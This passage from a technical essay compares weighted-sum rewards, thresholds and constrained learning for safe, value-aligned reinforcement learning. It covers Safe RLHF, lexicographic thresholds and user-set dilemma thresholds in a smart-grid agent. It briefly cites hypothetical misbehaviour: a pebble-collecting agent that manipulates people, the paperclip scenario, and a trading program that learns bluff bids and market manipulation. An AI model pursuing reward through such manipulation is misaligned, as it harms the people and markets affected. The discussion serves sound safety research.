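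Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking of policies because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does produce. This matters little for the car on its grid, where Q-learning converged on the intended policy, but it is a serious concern for language models, since the experiments discussed earlier suggest that their training often falls short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by approximating a non-linear rule with a single reward.

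They also describe moral-sounding instructions that concern possibilities instead of events, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this in any one known environment by penalising the states from which the start state can't be reached, but no single reward does so in every environment. Like the embedding weights, the penalties depend on a model of the world that may be wrong.

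### Any loss has a price

A fixed weight also sets an exchange rate between moral harm and task reward. At a moral weight of 51, the delivery robot avoids an injury that would earn it 50 extra points, but accepts one that would earn it 52. The embedding is safe only if the designer has correctly estimated the largest possible task gain. If the robot moves to a larger city or finds an unforeseen way to collect reward, its possible gain can exceed that estimate without any change in its weights.

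A designer can cap the total task reward for each run so that no gain can outweigh an injury. However, once the robot reaches the cap, it has no incentive to do more useful work. The alternative is to take the moral objective out of the sum and give it a threshold.

### Is a single reward enough?

The dispute over weights is part of a larger one about intelligence. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. They held that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. In their view, multi-objective methods solve special cases and do not usually generalise.

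In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents can learn intelligent behaviour by maximising reward, but dispute that the reward can always be a single number. They point out that a weighted sum misses compromises in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that some preferences, such as a lexicographic order, cannot be expressed as a single number. In response to the claim that a single reward is more general, they argue that a list of rewards is, because a single reward is a list with only one entry.

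The formal gap is narrower than the two titles suggest. If a reward may depend on the whole run, a designer can set the final reward equal to any utility function of the run's totals, including the household's product of comfort and emissions. A single number can then represent the priorities of anyone who judges each run by a fixed utility function. It still cannot represent strict priority over continuous scores, or rules that apply a non-linear formula to averages.

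Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger practical argument. An agent that has learned the return on each objective can switch to a new policy almost immediately when people's priorities change, while an agent that has received only the weighted total must learn again because it has no record of the separate returns.

Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and their brains assign food a higher value when they are hungry. This example also supports the case for a single reward, since a process with one objective produced all those drives. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an artificial agent with a single reward might develop something similar, but it would have to modify its own internal structure, and they think it more practical to build in several objectives from the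 start.

The disagreement is sharper on safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. They offer this as a route to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues compare it to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips. Vamplew and colleagues claim that with separate objectives people could see such a system's trade-offs more clearly and correct them, though they do not claim that this would guarantee control.

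Their everyday example, which is close to the household's, is a program that trades a home's solar power. The program might find that bluff bids or market manipulation make the most money, and they consider this unacceptable even when it maximises the reward. A weighted penalty would stop the bluffing only while the penalty exceeded the profit from it.

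## How do thresholds on separate rewards work, and where do they fail?

The owner of the solar trading program could forbid bluff bids outright, instead of adding a penalty for them, and let the program maximise profit within that limit. No amount of profit would then justify a bluff. The two main ways to enforce such a threshold are thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares options on one objective at a time, and constrained learning, which uses weights that change during training.

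### Comparing capped scores

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced thresholded lexicographic ordering in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. The user ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last. Two options are then compared as follows:

1. Cap every score at its threshold, so that a score r with threshold t becomes min(r, t).
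2. Compare the capped scores on the most important objective. The higher score wins.
3. If they are equal, move to the next objective.
4. If all the capped scores are equal, the option with the higher score on the last objective wins. That objective has no cap.

Suppose the household wants at least 3 on both comfort and low emissions every day. It ranks comfort first, emissions second and saving money last.

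| Plan | Comfort, capped at 3 | Low emissions, capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 |
| Green | 0 | 3 |

Green loses on comfort, and Comfort then loses to Mixed on emissions, so the rule selects Mixed without reference to money. Putting emissions first gives the same result. By stating only two minimum levels, the household gets the compromise that no fixed weights could select. Tercan and Prabhu value this ease of use, arguing that weights are hard to set when objectives are measured in different units, as money, time and carbon emissions are.

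### Weights that training finds

In constrained learning, the agent maximises one average return, R₀, while keeping the others above minimum levels t₁ to tₘ. The usual method combines everything into a single score called the Lagrangian:

L = R₀ + λ₁(R₁ − t₁) + … + λₘ(Rₘ − tₘ)

Each λ is a multiplier and cannot be negative. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy's score on L and adjusting the multipliers. It raises a multiplier after a shortfall and lowers it after a surplus, as with the weights in the patrol task.

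For fixed multipliers, the thresholds only add a constant to L, so the agent maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the main objective and λ on each of the others. Training finds the λ weights, and the designer chooses only the minimum levels.

Suppose the household maximises comfort and requires an average of at least 3 on low emissions. The plans then have these values of L.

| Multiplier | Comfort | Mixed | Green |
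|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

When the multiplier is below 1, the controller runs Comfort, which breaks the constraint, so the multiplier rises. When it is above 1, the controller runs Green and the multiplier falls. If the controller keeps switching, it can run Green on 30% of days and average (7, 3). This solves the problem as stated and gives more comfort than Mixed, but every day falls below 3 on one objective. The multipliers are weights, so they can't select Mixed either.

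The household can get Mixed by instead limiting the number of days when either score is below 3. If the controller records a violation on each such day and the limit is zero, Comfort is worth 10 − λ, Mixed 4 and Green −λ, so Mixed has the highest value once λ exceeds 6.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai and colleagues applied constrained learning to chatbots in 2023 with a method called Safe RLHF. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the method trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harmfulness. The chatbot maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold d:

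L = average of [r − λ(c − d)]

PPO updates the chatbot while λ adjusts, with the usual KL penalty on drift.

The threshold is meaningful only if the cost scale has a fixed zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a cost model learned from comparisons, where the chance that people judge one response more harmful than another depends only on the difference between the two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would not change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it could push an acceptable chatbot over the threshold. Developers therefore need other evidence to fix the zero, such as labels marking individual responses as safe or unsafe.

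The same paper calls the limit on average cost a relaxation of a limit on each response. If harmless replies have a cost of −1 and dangerous ones a cost of 9, a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply one time in ten has an average cost of 0, which meets a threshold of 0.

Some later methods tighten this constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Others simplify training. SafeDPO uses supervised learning, while the 2026 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which must be set correctly from the start, as in ethical embedding.

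*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the instability of changing multipliers, which also kept designers from deploying the patrol agent's latest policy. It adds "optimistic" steps to the updates of both the model and the multipliers so that the final model itself converges.

Safe RLHF's formulation remains a standard test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on it, though with a model of only about 70 million parameters.

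### How a threshold can select a dominated plan

A weighted sum with positive weights never ranks a dominated policy first, but a learning agent with a threshold can end up following one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet to make a delivery, then returns home with the payment. The agent chooses one of three routes for each leg.

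| Route | Outward leg: chance of success, average time | Return leg: chance of success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The goal is to take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of missions. The best fixed plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which completes 90% of missions and takes 14.5 time units on average.

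A Q-learning agent with thresholded lexicographic ordering does not find this plan. The success reward arrives only at the end of the mission, so when the ship reaches the other planet, its success score is 0 whichever route it took. On the return trip, teleporting fails the 88% threshold, while the direct and indirect routes both pass. The direct route is the faster of the two, so the agent always takes it back. The outward leg then has the following values.

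| Outward route | Chance of completing the mission | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | 81% | 12.61 |
| Teleport | 76.5% | 6.715 |

Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent flies out indirectly and returns directly. The best plan dominates this one, because it also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 14.5 units of time instead of 19.9.

The agent chooses the wrong return route because it ignores the risk of the outward leg. The threshold applies to the average over all missions, so the right choice at the other planet depends partly on the ships lost on the way there. Remembering past rewards does not help, because those ships never reach the second decision. Vamplew and colleagues credit Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati with identifying the same problem in automated planning in 2007.

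Judging each mission separately would avoid the problem, but the ship would then have to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units of time on average. Choosing between plans at random would give better averages. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly on 65% of missions, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, it succeeds on 90.25% of missions and takes 13.225 units of time on average. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this beats the best fixed plan but note that many applications need more consistent behaviour.

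### Attempts at repair

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested three repairs:

- **A penalty for losing the ship.** The agent loses a point on the success objective when a mission fails, so its expected score at the other planet reflects the risk of the outward leg.
- **Statistics over all missions.** The agent also estimates the average result of missions that never reach its current position.
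- **Committing to a whole plan.** The agent picks one of the nine possible plans before departure and follows it to the end.

They trained each version 20 times for 20,000 missions. They also repeated the experiments with a learning rate that fell to zero. The learning rate sets how far each new result moves an estimate, so lowering it stops a few lucky or unlucky missions from changing the agent's choice late in training.

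| Version | Best plan learned, constant rate | Best plan learned, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics over all missions | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Committing to a whole plan | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With a falling rate, the original algorithm learned the dominated plan all 20 times, so noise was not the cause. None of the repairs is a general solution, although they look successful in this table. When Ding and colleagues added one more stop to the direct outward route, the penalty version never found the best plan at a constant rate. When they swapped the travel times of the two legs, the version with extra statistics never found the best plan at either rate. Committing to a whole plan works in principle, but the number of plans grows too quickly. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are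 about 3.5 billion plans.

The results at a constant rate show how sensitive a threshold is to noise. In one training run, several unlikely successes in a row lifted the estimated success rate of flying directly both ways above 88%, although the true rate is 81%. For a while, the agent rated this plan the best. Ding and colleagues explain that small errors usually lead an agent with a single reward to confuse actions of similar value, but with a threshold, the same errors can make it switch between actions with very different results.

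### When only the last step meets the threshold

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which can occur even without chance events. Their agent has to reach the exit of a maze and, as a second priority, avoid bad tiles. It earns a reward only at the exit.

Suppose the reward for leaving the maze and its threshold are both 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The last step is worth 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Every action except the last is below the threshold, so the agent keeps maximising the first objective by taking the shortest path, which crosses the bad tiles. Without discounting, any action that leaves the exit within reach is worth 1. The agent is then free to avoid the bad tiles, but it has no reason to leave the maze.

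Their alternative trains the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. It works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and adjusts each update so that it does not undo progress on more important ones. They tested it in two mazes of kinds that the Q-learning approach fails to solve. It can solve them but not reliably, reaching a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 training runs in one maze and 4 of 10 in the other. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds that the method needs thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning.

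### Out of reach, or already met

Even with perfect estimates, a small change in a threshold can cause a large change in behaviour. If the household raises both thresholds from 4 to 4.1, Mixed no longer meets either one. Its capped scores are (4, 4), while Comfort's are (4.1, 0). With comfort ranked first, the controller switches from Mixed to Comfort, which has the worst possible score on emissions. With emissions first, it switches to Green.

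No plan can meet both of the new thresholds, so the rule puts the most important objective first, however low the other scores. Constrained learning fails differently. If the household requires an average of at least 6 on each objective, no mixture of plans can achieve it, because the two averages never add up to more than 10. The multipliers then keep growing, and any other objective, such as saving money, counts for less and less.

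To detect this problem, Tercan and Prabhu suggest solving a constrained problem with only the most important threshold, then adding the others in order of priority until no policy meets them all. This shows which thresholds are compatible, but it can require solving one constrained problem for each objective.

A user can also state a slack, which is how far a result may fall below the best available one. Tercan and Prabhu contrast the threshold "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with the slack "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". There is always an option within the slack, but it may be a bad one. If the household accepts a comfort score up to 6 below the best, it gets Mixed on a normal day. On a day when the best available score is 5, it would accept −1. Wray and colleagues proved that one slack-based method finds the desired policy if the slacks are chosen appropriately, but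 Tercan and Prabhu say such slacks are generally too tight to express what users want.

Once a reward reaches its threshold, the agent is indifferent to further increases in it. With both thresholds at 3 and money as the last objective, a plan scoring (3, 3) beats one scoring (9, 9) if it costs one cent less. If the two plans cost the same, they tie, even though the second scores higher on both rewards. This indifference is more troubling when the objectives are moral. A delivery robot limited to one injury per thousand trips has no reason to prefer a route that causes one per million trips.

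A poorly designed switch at the threshold can even reward failure. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and scores each idea 0 or 1 on five primary and four secondary criteria. Once an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary ones. Below that threshold, it counts all nine to encourage early progress.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward by the printed formula |
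|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

Under this formula, an idea that fails two primary criteria can receive a higher reward than a perfect one, which reverses the intended priority. A rule that capped the primary score and used the secondary criteria only to break ties would avoid this.

### Low-impact agents and breakable bottles

Designers have also used thresholds to limit side effects. A low-impact agent has one objective for its task and another for changing as little else as possible, and the second usually takes priority. Designers measure the agent's impact by comparing the state of the world with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

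The choice of impact measure matters as much as the threshold. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, warn that some measures give an agent an incentive to prevent all irreversible changes, including those made by other agents. A strict threshold on such a measure would make the agent interfere more. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) finds promising early results but important unsolved problems. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) proposes a new measure of impact and tests it with multi-objective methods.

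BreakableBottles is a toy problem for low-impact agents in which an agent has to deliver bottles and may drop and break some on the way. An agent with a threshold first secures an acceptable level of safety and only then works on the task. A smoother alternative gives diminishing credit for gains, makes losses exponentially worse as they grow, and adds up the results. For example, if a gain of x counts as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 3 as −19.1. An agent with a smooth rule of this kind learned faster than one with a threshold on three of the four tasks tested, including BreakableBottles, and performed equally well after training.

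This evidence concerns learning speed on small problems and doesn't show that the smooth rule gives stronger protection. A large enough gain can still outweigh a loss under the rule. The results also depend heavily on units. If a scale is made ten times finer, a loss of 3 becomes a loss of 30, and the penalty for it is about 10 trillion. The rule's supporters acknowledge that calibrating the scales is an unsolved problem.

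Some sceptics ask whether such a rule is just a single reward with a complicated formula. Its supporters reply that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action, which keeps the transparency and flexibility of separate rewards. Applying the curve to each reward as it arrives is more cautious, because good moments can't offset bad ones before the curve is applied, but the agent then learns more slowly.

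They also suggest combining the two approaches, because a strict ranking becomes unwieldy with many objectives. Safety objectives would trade off smoothly against one another, and the group as a whole would take priority over performance. The group would still need a threshold. If its combined score were continuous and had no cap, two options would rarely tie exactly, so performance would hardly ever affect the choice.

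### The threshold as a moral choice

Someone has to set the threshold, however it is enforced. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calls it an "ethical hyper-parameter". A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training, and this one determines what counts as fulfilling a duty.

In the thesis's rescue simulation, a robot sees someone drowning on the far side of a bridge, but another person is standing on the bridge, and the robot might push them into the water if it hurries across. The robot's duty to rescue conflicts with its duty not to push if rescuing means hurrying as fast as possible. With a threshold that allows a slightly later arrival, the robot can wait for the bridge to clear and fulfil both duties.

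That may be the right decision, but the threshold has removed the conflict from the robot's reasoning. If asked to explain itself, the robot would report that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue, even though onlookers saw it stand still while someone drowned. The thesis argues that any explanation must therefore include the threshold.

It also argues that programmers should not set the threshold, because the choice is moral as well as technical. The threshold should come from the same feedback that teaches the robot its duties, given by a "moral judge" such as a group of stakeholders. The judge must also be able to set no threshold, because the idea that a duty need only be fulfilled well enough is a contested moral view.

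The thesis considers a more transparent design, in which the robot prioritizes the duty not to push only if it expects the rescue to go well enough despite the wait. This rule also contains a threshold, but it is visible among the robot's reasons, so people can dispute it. The thesis leaves open how a judge would supply the number, and asking users for thresholds directly raises the same difficulty.

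## How would a system ask its user for thresholds and settle dilemmas?

A system could get its thresholds from its user, as Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) propose in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*. Their system keeps a separate reward for each moral value, such as well-being or environmental sustainability, and the user sets how well an action must do on each. When no available action meets every threshold, the system treats the situation as a dilemma, asks the user what to do, and applies the answer in similar situations.

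The method, QSOM-MORL, combines multi-objective Q-learning with self-organising maps, which are grids of sample points used to group continuous sensor readings and control settings into a manageable number of states and actions. A thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, describes a slightly simpler version at greater length.

### What an average hides

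The chapter first criticizes aggregation for hiding differences between actions. If three actions have learned values of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two moral values, all three average 0.5, so an agent that compares only averages has no basis for choosing among them. Yet the first action half satisfies both values, while each of the others sacrifices one completely. Other formulas have the same problem. The minimum, for example, is 0.2 for both (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

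Ties alone are a weak objection to weighted sums, because anyone willing to trade comfort against emissions will be indifferent between some pairs of outcomes, and thresholds create ties too. The stronger objection is that the designer's formula settles conflicts before users know about them. The thesis's concluding chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, adds that weights assume a numerical exchange rate between moral values, so it defines a preference as a choice of action.

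### Finding actions to offer

In a separate phase before deployment, the agent learns a range of actions to choose from, using several "exploration profiles", each with its own weights. With four moral values, there are five profiles. One gives every value a weight of 0.25, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the rest.

Each profile keeps a set of actions and a learned value for each action on every objective. It tries an action with some random noise added to the settings, and moves the stored action towards the noisy version if

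w·r + γ × (best w·Q in the next state) > w·Q of the stored action

Here w is the profile's list of weights, r is the list of rewards just received, and Q is a list of learned values. The dot stands for a weighted sum.

Because of the small weights, a specialised profile's weighted sum still rises when other values improve and its main value stays the same. Chaput and colleagues also say that these weights are too small for gains on other values to offset a loss on the main one, but that holds only for large losses. A loss of 0.05 on the main value lowers the weighted sum by 0.045, and gains of 0.5 on each of the other three raise it by 0.05, so the sum would still increase.

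An agent that has tried some actions more often than others could present its user with false dilemmas. If it has tried one action many times and values it at (0.8, 0.7), and has tried another only once and values it at (1, 0.3), the user seems to face a trade-off. But the second action's true value might be (0.75, 0.3), which is worse on both objectives. The version in the thesis therefore always tries the action it has used least in the current state. This reduced the average standard deviation in the number of tries from 2.4 with random selection to 0.4.

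### Thresholds as percentages

A learned value of 6 is hard for a user to interpret, partly because these values grow during training. QSOM-MORL therefore also learns a "theoretical" value, which is what the action would be worth if every reward were the maximum of 1. An action's score is its learned value as a percentage of its theoretical value, so a learned value of 6 scores 86% if the theoretical value is 7 and 55% if it is 11.

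Once training has settled, this percentage is a discounted average of the expected rewards:

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

A threshold on the discounted sum of comfort doesn't guarantee comfort in every hour. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, two hours of zero comfort followed by perfect comfort from then on score 81% of the maximum, which passes a threshold of 80%.

The thesis describes a threshold of 80% as a share of "the maximum attainable", but the theoretical maximum may be unattainable. On a freezing night with an empty battery, perhaps no action can score 80% on both comfort and emissions.

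The definitions follow from these percentages:

- An action is acceptable if it reaches the user's threshold on every moral value.
- A situation is a dilemma if none of the available actions is acceptable.

The thesis first tried defining a dilemma without thresholds, as any situation with more than one non-dominated action. Every situation then counted as a dilemma. For example, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) does not dominate (0.900001, 0, 0, 0), although hardly anyone would hesitate between them.

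Under the final definition, a situation can still count as a dilemma when the values don't conflict. For example, if one action scores (60%, 60%) and all others score lower on both values, that action is clearly the best, but it misses thresholds of 80% and 75%, so the situation counts as a dilemma. The scores may be low because of a power cut or because the agent has learned badly.

### Two decisions with thresholds of 80% and 75%

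Suppose the household requires 80% on comfort and 75% on low emissions. The agent has learned these percentages for two situations, with comfort listed first.

| Action | Mild afternoon | Freezing evening, battery empty |
|---|---|---|
| Full power from the grid | 95%, 65% | 95%, 40% |
| Half power from the grid | 82%, 86% | 70%, 70% |
| Heat from the battery | 98%, 76% | not available |
| Wait | 50%, 95% | 45%, 92% |

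In the afternoon, the agent discards full grid power because the battery is better for both comfort and emissions. Waiting fails the comfort threshold. Half power and the battery both meet the thresholds, so there is no dilemma, and the agent picks the battery because it has the higher sum, 174 to 168. A household that cared twice as much about emissions as about comfort would prefer half power, but the agent does not ask how the household weighs the two.

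In the evening no action passes, so the agent shows the household the three remaining actions. If two of them had settings within 3% of each other on every control, it would hide one. The household picks half power and defines a context, which is a range for each sensor reading within which the agent should repeat the choice. If the household sets the context to temperatures below 0 °C between 18:00 and 23:00, the agent will use half power on the next such evening without asking.

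The household could avoid the question by stating alternatives, such as "80% and 75%, or at least 65% on both". The thesis suggests such "or" sets as future work, and the 2023 paper adopts them. In an example from Chaput and colleagues' conference slides, (90%, 50%) passes the set "60% and 60%, or 80% and 50%" because it meets the second alternative.

These sets can express standards that no minimum weighted sum can. The slides' set accepts (60%, 60%) and (80%, 50%) but rejects (70%, 55%), which lies halfway between them. If two points reach a minimum weighted sum, the point halfway between them always does too. Few users are likely to want this gap, though, and closing it would require adding another alternative to the set.

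### When to reuse an answer

The thesis tried two automatic ways of grouping similar dilemmas. The first grouped situations that all five profiles sorted into the same states. It produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, most of which occurred only once. The second, a clustering algorithm, kept creating new groups because early dilemmas were so far apart. The thesis then left the grouping to users, because a change from 49% to 50% comfort may matter to someone while a change from 2:00 to 2:01 does not.

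Contexts are simple to check but crude. A night from 22:00 to 6:00 crosses midnight, so the user has to define two contexts for it. The agent also stores the chosen action but not the reason for it. Half power may be a good compromise at −1 °C and leave the house too cold at −15 °C, but the agent will use it at both temperatures. The thesis suggests that an agent could instead learn rules such as "choose the action that maximises well-being", which would still work if the available actions changed.

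### The experiments in the 2023 paper

Both works use a simulated smart grid in which each agent manages a building's energy. The agent observes 11 quantities, including its battery charge and the energy available locally, and controls six. Its four rewards cover well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

In the paper's first experiment, Chaput and colleagues tested the range of learned actions without using thresholds. After 10,000 training steps, they generated 20 random lists of weights and ran a policy for each. All the policies came close to a perfect score on at least one value but scored only about 0.2 on the environment. The hypervolume was 0.103 out of a possible 1, which they attribute to weak exploration. Because the environmental scores were near 0.2, the hypervolume could hardly have exceeded 0.2, whatever the other scores were.

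The paper also takes a low sparsity score of 0.023 to mean that the front has no gaps. But the experiment chose every action by a weighted sum, so it could not show whether the agents had missed compromises that weighted sums never select.

In the second experiment, one of the three authors played the user. The agent had 45 candidate actions at each step. Removing dominated actions left 5 to 28, and removing near-duplicates left 2 to 7, with an average of about 4. The user defined 42 contexts over 10,000 steps, most of them early on.

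### The experiment in the thesis

The thesis trained its five profiles alongside 26 other agents, which represented 20 households, five offices and a school. Its author was then the only human user, and he gave 42 answers over 10,000 steps. His first context matched only the opening step, when most readings were still at their default values. The second covered about 400 steps and the third about 800. Questions became rare after roughly step 50. Filtering reduced the number of options from 8–25 to 2–6.

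All 10,000 steps were dilemmas, and the author suspects he set his thresholds too high. He calls this a worst case, since lower thresholds would have meant fewer questions. As a result, the experiment never tested the thresholds' main purpose, which is to separate situations the agent can handle alone from those it cannot.

A low number of questions is also weak evidence that the agent learned what the user wanted. A user who set every range as wide as possible would have to answer only once. In the thesis, the agent used 42 answers to decide the other 9,958 steps, and neither work reports how often the user would have made the same choice in those steps.

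Simulated users could have provided this check, because a fixed rule gives the right answer at every step. The thesis describes three:

- **The flexible ecologist** maximises environmental sustainability among actions that meet a minimum level of well-being. If there are none, it maximises well-being.
- **The activist ecologist** maximises well-being among actions that meet an environmental minimum. If there are none, it maximises environmental sustainability.
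- **The contextualized budget** profile maximises affordability by day and well-being by night.

The first two profiles are thresholded lexicographic rules, the first ranking well-being highest and the second ranking the environment highest. On the freezing evening, with minimums of 80%, the flexible ecologist would choose full power and the activist would wait. The thesis describes a plan to use these profiles to show that agents learn behaviour that matches their users' preferences, but it reports no results for them.

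### Where weighted sums remain

QSOM-MORL spares users from choosing weights, but it still uses weighted sums during exploration to decide which changes to keep. No profile's weights would favour a compromise like Mixed over both extremes, although such an action can still survive because the noise is small and each profile keeps several actions. The thesis suggests replacing its hand-picked profiles with curiosity-driven exploration, because the profiles may leave gaps between the regions they explore.

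Weights also affect the percentages that users see. An action's learned value includes future rewards, which the algorithm estimates by assuming that the agent will keep following the same profile's weights. Once deployed, the agent follows the user's choices instead. The comfort percentage shown for an action from a comfort-focused profile may therefore depend on later decisions that the user never makes. When the agent compares actions from different profiles, it compares values based on different assumptions about what it will do later.

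Finally, the agent chooses among acceptable actions by an unweighted sum, as it did on the mild afternoon. The sum matters less when thresholds are high, since few actions pass. With thresholds of zero, every action passes and the agent maximises the sum. The thesis presents this range of settings as a benefit, because users can decide how much to delegate.

### Do thresholds that are too high cost only effort?

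The thesis recommends erring toward high thresholds. If thresholds are too low, the agent settles conflicts it should have shown the user. If they are too high, it burdens the user with too many questions, but according to the thesis it at least does not take unwanted actions.

That would be true if the user answered every question afresh, but the agent reuses answers and checks contexts only when no action is acceptable. Suppose the household chose full grid power on the freezing evening and defined the context as any time from 12:00 to 23:00, at any temperature. With thresholds of 80% and 75%, this does no harm on the mild afternoon, because the battery meets both thresholds and the agent never checks the context. With thresholds of 99%, the afternoon becomes a dilemma, so the agent applies the context and heats from the grid at (95%, 65%), although the battery would score (98%, 76%). The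 higher thresholds lead to a worse result on both values. Users who are tired of questions are also more likely to define such broad contexts.

Another problem is that users are not always available. The thesis notes that nobody should have to get up at 3:00 to settle a dilemma, and suggests that the agent could act at random or maximise the average until the user responds. If the thresholds are so high that every situation is a dilemma, the agent will follow that default whenever the user is away, unless an earlier answer applies.

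### The pressure to accept less

Users need to know what the agent can achieve to set useful thresholds. In the thesis, environmental sustainability was harder to satisfy than the other values, so using the same threshold for all four could leave the agent with no acceptable action. But the author worries that showing users the agent's performance may lead them to lower their expectations too far and "reduce the desirable to the automatable".

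The design adds to this pressure because each threshold both records what the user finds acceptable and determines how often the agent asks questions. If the agent can score only 20% on the environment, a user who wants 60% will face a dilemma in every situation. The user can reduce the number of dilemmas only by declaring 20% acceptable, and the agent then treats that number as the user's moral standard. Separate settings for the standard and the frequency of questions would let users keep their standards while being asked less often.

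A later questionnaire suggests that people find thresholds hard to set. Chaput (2025), in *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, reports that respondents read a description of the smart grid, set their thresholds and then worked through four situations. They struggled to give numbers without any context. One respondent suggested inferring preferences from choices instead, which is how other methods estimate weights. The thesis had similarly suggested learning thresholds from how users settle dilemmas.

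Most respondents wanted to make the decisions themselves. In 75 answers they were satisfied with the system calling a situation a dilemma, and in 17 they were not. One dissatisfied respondent wanted the system to handle the situation because they had other things to do. If each respondent rated all four situations, these answers came from a few dozen people at most. The respondents were also not living with a system that interrupted them every day.

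Respondents also wanted to edit the proposed actions. Chaput points out that this could disrupt the rest of the plan, since an action may be the best choice only if the agent then continues as planned.

### Preferences that change

A user can revise a stored choice by changing its context or its action, although the thesis's prototype had no interface for this. The learned actions are fixed at deployment, so the agent cannot adapt if the environment or the rewards change. In their 2024 review, Deschamps and colleagues therefore class QSOM-MORL as user-centred but not adaptable.

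The group has since worked on changing preferences within Acceler-AI, a French research project that runs from 2023 to 2027. LIRIS's *Acceler-AI Project* page describes the aim as letting people and AI systems develop ethical behaviour together over a system's lifetime. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed result, a method for training an agent on a series of utility functions, which need not be weighted sums. The agent must handle all of them with one neural network of fixed size. It is given the current function but keeps no record of earlier ones. The method uses the per-run criterion because a good average would not satisfy a passenger who needs a minimum of speed and comfort every day.

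The method turns each utility function into a grid of numbers:

1. Rescale the return on each objective to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the space of possible returns into equal cells.
3. Average the utility within each cell.
4. Multiply the strengths of the network's connections by these averages, one per connection, and leave any remaining connections unchanged.

For the household, let utility be 1 if a run reaches 80% on comfort and 75% on low emissions, and 0 otherwise. In a two-by-two grid, the average utility is then 0 in three cells. In the fourth, where both scores are above 50%, two-fifths of the comfort range and half of the emissions range meet the thresholds, so the average is 0.2. Similar preferences produce similar grids, so they use similar parts of the network, which is meant to help the agent transfer what it has learned.

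Each added objective makes the grid coarser. A layer with 4,096 connections has room for 64 divisions per objective with two objectives, 16 with three and 4 with six.

Deschamps and colleagues compared soft masking with a plain version of the same learning algorithm and two established additions to it. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to connections that mattered for earlier tasks, and context-dependent gating switches off a different part of the network for each task. The table gives the average utility after training on a separate set of randomly generated preferences.

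| Task | Objectives | Plain | Consolidation | Gating | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.420 | not reported | not reported | 0.460 |
| Four-Room | 3 | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

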